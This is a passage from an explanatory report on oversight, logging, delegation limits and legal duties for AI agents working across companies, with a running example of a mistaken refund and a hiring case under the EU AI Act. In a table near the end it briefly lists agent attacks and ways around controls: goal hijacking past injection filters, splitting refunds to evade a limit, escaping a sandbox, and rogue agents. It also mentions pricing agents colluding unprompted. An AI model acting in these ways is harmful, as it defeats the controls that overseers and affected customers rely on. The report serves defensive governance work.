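3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the retailer can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log that only accepts additions.
4. The retailer finds the receipt using a hash of its token, checks the signature and decrypts it.

The receipt contains only hashes, so the retailer also has to keep the original messages. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time on a laptop, excluding the time to send it to a public log. The main obstacle is that the carrier has to do the work for the retailer's benefit. Figuera reports no adoption and acknowledges that services have no inherent reason to take part. Sello also can't reveal an action for which no service issued a receipt, or detect a false receipt from a service that colludes with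 the agent's operator.

Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes an existing agent tool that creates a signed receipt for every A2A message it sends or receives. The signature helps show that nobody has changed the receipt since, but if only one party signed it, the other could still dispute it.

A set of valid messages may still lack the evidence for a decision. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that checks a whole case. In its insurance claim example, a doctor starts the case, one agent orders a test, another returns the result and a third handles the claim. The program hashes each event and each link between events, and combines these into one hash for the case. It then checks that every required event is present, belongs to the same case and comes in the right order. If the lab result was missing from the beginning, the program rejects the claim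 even though all the hashes can be valid.

The program accepted the complete case and rejected all 13 altered versions. Alshammari and Bahsi designed the alterations themselves and used synthetic records, so the test shows that the program applies its rules correctly but not how well it would handle real disputes. A verdict of "supported" means only that the required evidence exists, not that the lab result is correct. The program also relies on someone having preserved the records honestly. For the refund, the carrier would have to hand over its scan and search records and agree with the retailer on which ones a claim of "lost" requires.

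### Audit rights and limits on delegation

The retailer could instead leave the evidence with the carrier and reserve the right to inspect it. The contract might require the carrier to keep its traces for a year and produce the one for a disputed parcel within five working days. Audit clauses are common in outsourcing contracts, though it is unclear how many already cover agents' traces. They need no new protocol, but they help only after the money has gone, and they require negotiation, storage and staff time. A small retailer may also lack the bargaining power to get one from a large carrier.

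A contract can forbid the carrier to pass the question on, or allow it to ask only named subcontractors. Software can enforce part of this limit. *AIP* (2026) describes a credential to which each agent adds a block when it delegates, so the final recipient can see the whole chain and refuse a request that has been delegated too many times. In a test with several agents, the credential added 2.35 milliseconds, under 0.1% of the total time. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but it still needs testing on live A2A work between companies. Acharya proposes a similar credential that also carries a spending allowance, which shrinks as agents use it.

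Counting the hops in a delegation chain doesn't limit what each agent may do. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a chain of four parties in a simulated medical reimbursement. Their prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The one it missed showed that nothing required an agent to narrow the authority it passed on.

The carrier can also get around a technical limit accidentally. If its agent uses the carrier's own credential to query the courier's agent, the retailer's credential never reaches the courier and nobody counts the extra hop, so only the contract covers that case. A strict ban might also make the answer worse, since the courier may be the only company that knows where the parcel is.

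The retailer can start with an audit clause and ask the carrier for the last scan time whenever it reports a package as "lost". Both measures cost less than a new system of receipts, and the carrier probably already has the data.

### When every log is complete and the refund is wrong

Suppose the courier left the coffee machine with a neighbour and recorded the delivery in its own system. The carrier's agent checked only whether the parcel was on the van.

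| Company | What its log contains | The rule it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | Parcel left with neighbour; asked "Is it on the van?"; answered "no" | Answer the question asked |
| Carrier | No scan for six days; not on the van; answered "lost" | Five days without a scan counts as lost |
| Retailer | Carrier reported a loss; paid $430 | Refund up to $500 after the carrier confirms a loss |

Anyone who could read all three logs would find the mistake in minutes, but would still have to decide who is responsible. Zhang and colleagues' method looks for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here the courier could have mentioned the neighbour, the carrier could have asked a better question, or the retailer could have asked for the last scan. Any of these would have prevented the payment, yet each agent followed its own company's rules. The fault is in how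 the companies' rules combine, which nobody could see from a single agent's log.

Accountability has to rest with the people and companies that chose those rules. At the retailer, that person is the head of customer service, who sponsors the refund agent and accepted the carrier's word as sufficient evidence for a payment. Nobody reviewed this refund because someone had decided that review was unnecessary. The carrier should answer for its definition of "lost" and for asking the courier too narrow a question. The retailer has no contract with the courier, so any claim against the courier would normally have to come from the carrier.

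The two companies can make this easier by each naming a person responsible for the connection between their agents, including the definition of "lost". They can also agree that the carrier will repay the refund whenever a parcel it reported lost had been delivered. The carrier would then have a financial reason to keep its evidence and to demand the same promise from the courier.

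## What laws and standards require

The retailer and the carrier can agree on who pays for a mistaken refund, but they must still follow the law. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, sets detailed duties on logs and human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These do not include the refund agent.

### Which agents count as high-risk

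The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways a system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing.

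Annex III is a closed list of purposes, and it applies regardless of how much an agent can do unsupervised. Most ordinary company agents, such as those that pay refunds, write software or reorder stock, therefore fall outside it, even if they handle millions of dollars. The refund agent would become high-risk if the retailer let it offer instalments and judge whether a customer could repay them, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list. That entry makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the fraud-check agent would not be high-risk.

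Some legal duties still apply to agents outside the list. Since August 2026, for example, a company that builds a customer service agent has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Screening job applicants is on the list. Suppose the retailer receives 800 applications for a warehouse manager's job and uses three agents. One extracts each applicant's work history, another ranks the applicants, and a third books interviews with the 40 people a recruiter picks from the ranking.

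The Act exempts a system with a listed purpose if it only does a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves finished human work or looks for deviations from past decisions. The exemption doesn't cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating people from their personal data, so the retailer's ranking agent can't qualify. The extraction agent might qualify on its own, but the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The ranking depends on the extracted work histories, so both agents would be high-risk. The booking agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, because it doesn't influence who gets an interview.

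Having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't change the classification either. Angene (2026) also warns employers about this in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper.

The Commission published this draft on 19 May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The final version won't bind the courts either.

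### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. The regulation cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

Systems already in use before those dates have a further grace period, which lasts until someone significantly changes their design. A retailer that launches its screening agents in November 2027 could therefore delay the duties, which creates an incentive to launch early. The delay may be short, because companies often give agents new models, tools and instructions. The amendment doesn't specify which of these changes are significant for an agent. A registry that keeps dated versions of the agents would at least record what the retailer changed and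 when.

### What the Act requires of logs and people

The Act divides most duties between a provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses a system under its authority. A retailer that builds its own screening agents is both a provider and a deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
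| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the article's other duties in full. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses screening agents to help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the agents present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend them and inform the provider and the authorities. The retailer therefore has to be able to stop its agents, which a control plane that can only observe them would not allow.

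Six months is the minimum, and the retention period has to suit the system's purpose. If a rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim after eight months, the retailer should keep the logs for longer. Data protection law may require it to delete some personal details sooner. The 30 days suggested earlier for keeping full messages about refunds would be too short for the screening agents' messages if those are part of the automatic log.

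The Act is less specific about what to record. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. The Act lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, so the retailer has to decide which events matter in hiring. OpenTelemetry's default settings would be a poor choice because they would leave the scores out of the trace if the ranking agent got them from a tool.

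### What the records would prove about a hiring decision

Suppose a rejected applicant complains and an authority asks for the retailer's records.

| Question | What the control plane can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system keep logs? | A trace for each application, with dates | Whether any steps are missing |
| Did a person oversee it? | The recruiter's name, decision and time | Whether the recruiter read the application, and had the training and authority to disagree |
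| Could someone stop it? | Results of tests of the stop button | Whether staff would notice a problem in time |
| Was the ranking fair? | The scores and the version of the agent | Whether the scores predict good work, and whether they disadvantage a group |

The second row is the hardest to settle. As with refund approvals, the log would contain 760 human decisions even if the recruiter spent only three seconds on each rejection. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 for this reason. Many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercises, and such logs don't capture them. No court has settled whether this reading of the Act is correct, but the practical point is sound.

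IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the agent is usually right. To find out which, the retailer could ask recruiters to judge 100 applications without seeing the ranking. If they choose to interview 12 people whom the agent ranked too low, but only one such person per 100 applications when they can see the ranking, they are probably deferring to it.

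Fairness is also hard to judge from individual traces. Suppose four of the 200 applicants over 50 get interviews (2%), compared with 36 of the other 600 (6%). Every trace could contain a sensible explanation and a recruiter's approval, and the difference would appear only when someone compared the groups. It wouldn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant experience, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

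To make the same comparison for ethnicity or disability, the retailer needs data that EU law protects with extra strictness. The July amendment allows deployers as well as providers to use such data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must not pass the data to other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The retailer should therefore keep this data out of any traces it sends to an outside monitoring vendor.

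### When several companies' agents screen the applicants

Suppose the ranking agent uses A2A to ask an assessment company's agent to mark the applicants' written tests. That agent sends the tests written in Polish to a translation company's agent, which mistranslates one applicant's "I led a team of 30" as "I was in a team of 30", so the applicant gets a lower score.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the translation agent's developer never intended it for hiring, responsibility for that use would fall on whoever built it into the screening system. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes a lawyer who also expects companies to take on a provider's duties when they modify or rebrand someone else's system. The Commission's approach of assessing linked agents as one system also stops companies from avoiding the rules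 by splitting the work into small pieces.

But the responsible company may not have the evidence. Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep only the logs "under their control". The retailer must keep its own logs, which contain the low score. If the translation company's service isn't high-risk, these articles don't require it to keep anything, and it might delete the faulty translation within a week. The applicant would then know which company to complain to, but that company couldn't explain what had happened.

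Article 25 is meant to prevent this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with its suppliers about the information and access it needs. That works badly if an agent finds a new supplier in a registry while marking a test, because the provider doesn't know about that supplier in advance. The provider also has to classify its system before putting it into service, so the agents it assesses would differ from those that later mark the test. For high-risk work, the retailer should allow its agents to use only named suppliers, and require those suppliers to do the same.

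Supervision may be divided too. Under the July amendment, the EU's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise outside companies that use those systems. If the retailer buys a screening agent from the company that developed the agent's model, one complaint could therefore involve both the AI Office and a national authority.

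### Limits on monitoring the staff who use agents

When Maria asks her assistant to issue refunds, the trace records her name, her instructions and the time of each request. The retailer collected these traces to supervise the assistant, but after a few weeks it could also use them to infer when she starts work, how fast she is and when she takes breaks.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these records, and the amended AI Act leaves it in force. The retailer needs a legal basis for collecting the data, a specific purpose that it has explained to staff, and a deletion date. It can collect only the data that purpose requires. Maria's consent would usually be a weak basis, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. If the retailer told staff that it keeps traces for security, it couldn't simply start using them to rank people by speed.

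In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an employee after reading his private messages on a chat account that he was supposed to use for customers. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. Among other things, they had not checked whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The European court also found that a general ban on private use of company software did not remove his right to privacy.

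National employment law can add limits. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, has a say when a company introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A control plane that names users would normally fall under that rule, however the company plans to use the names. US law is generally more permissive, although New York, for example, requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring.

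The monitoring software can also be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A plain list of tool calls isn't such a system, but a model that graded Maria's requests probably would be if the retailer used the grades in her annual review. From December 2027, the retailer would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a model. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that employment law can apply when the output of such tools influences promotion or dismissal.

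These limits make it harder to check human oversight. IMDA recommends looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from their colleagues', which means monitoring individual employees. The retailer can often start with team-wide figures and look at individuals only if those figures suggest a problem. It can also replace names with codes in routine traces and let only a few people link the codes to names. The approval of a $2,500 refund still needs a real name, because someone has to be accountable for it.

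### Official guidance in the United States and Singapore

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative to help industry write standards for AI agents, support open protocols, and research agent security and identity (*AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The research includes ways for agents to prove their identity to people and to other agents. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary. In the initiative's first months, NIST mostly asked for comments, so companies had little to comply with.

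One of the papers NIST put out for comment is about how Maria's identity can get lost along a chain of agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would study how to trace an action to the agent that performed it, and then to the person who delegated the authority. NIST wants to adapt existing login standards such as OAuth, which should make adoption easier.

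Singapore's framework is much more detailed. The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA asks companies to limit the risks before launch, make named people accountable, use technical controls and tests, and give users the information and training they need.

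IMDA also warns that agents with different goals can conflict, for example when a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly and a revenue agent blocks them. Pricing agents at competing companies might also settle on higher prices without being told to collude. IMDA therefore advises companies to test agents together as well as separately, including what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one of them. It also recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, like the short list of permitted answers that the retailer could agree with the carrier.

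For outside vendors' agents, IMDA recommends clear contracts, disclosure of how the agents handle data, and logs of their tool calls. If a vendor can't provide these, the company should give the agent less to do. In one of the framework's case studies, the drug company MSD goes further and by default confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform. This avoids many problems of delegation between companies, but also gives up much of the collaboration between different vendors' agents that A2A is meant to enable.

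The case studies show what companies do but are weaker evidence that it works. Dayos, a software company, lets its agent handle 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer and has a reviewer audit a sample every two weeks. Its case study gives the money saved on software licences but not the number of requests the agent got wrong. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk.

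### What it means to "cover" the OWASP list

Security vendors more often refer to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, an industry checklist released in December 2025 that has no legal force. Microsoft says its toolkit addresses the full list. For each risk, the table gives an example of a product feature that a vendor could count as covering it, and a way harm could still occur.

| Risk | Feature that could count as coverage | How harm could still occur |
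|---|---|---|
| Hijacking an agent's goal | Prompt injection filter | The filter misses an attack |
| Misuse of tools | Limit on each refund | The agent pays two smaller refunds for one order |
| Abuse of identity and privileges | Separate account for each agent | The account has too many permissions |
| Compromised suppliers | Signed plugins | A dishonest developer signs a harmful plugin |
| Unexpected code execution | Isolated test environment | The code escapes through an unknown flaw |
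| Poisoned memory or context | Checks on stored information | A plausible falsehood passes |
| Insecure communication between agents | Encrypted messages and logins | A correctly logged-in agent sends a false answer |
| Cascading failures | Automatic cut-off | The cut-off comes after 30 bad payments |
| Exploiting people's trust in agents | Human approval | The reviewer approves without reading |
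| Rogue agents | Kill switch | Nobody notices the problem for two hours |

Each of the ten features may be worth having, but two products that cover the whole list can still differ enormously in how well they prevent the same risk. If attackers make 50 attempts to hijack an agent, a filter that stops 60% of them lets 20 through, while one that stops 98% lets one through.

To show that a product prevents attacks, a vendor would have to report how often attacks succeed with and without it, and how much legitimate work it blocks. The attackers in the test should know about the defence and try to get around it. The FORGE results include success rates for both attacks and ordinary tasks, which makes them more informative than a completed checklist.

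IMDA refers readers to another OWASP document, a catalogue of threats to agents, to help them work out how someone might attack a particular system. The top ten can serve the same purpose. The retailer could go through it with the carrier and ask, for each risk, what would happen to parcel 7710 and the $430. The screening agents would also need a separate fairness test, because OWASP's list is about security, and agents that always ranked older applicants last could pass on all ten risks.
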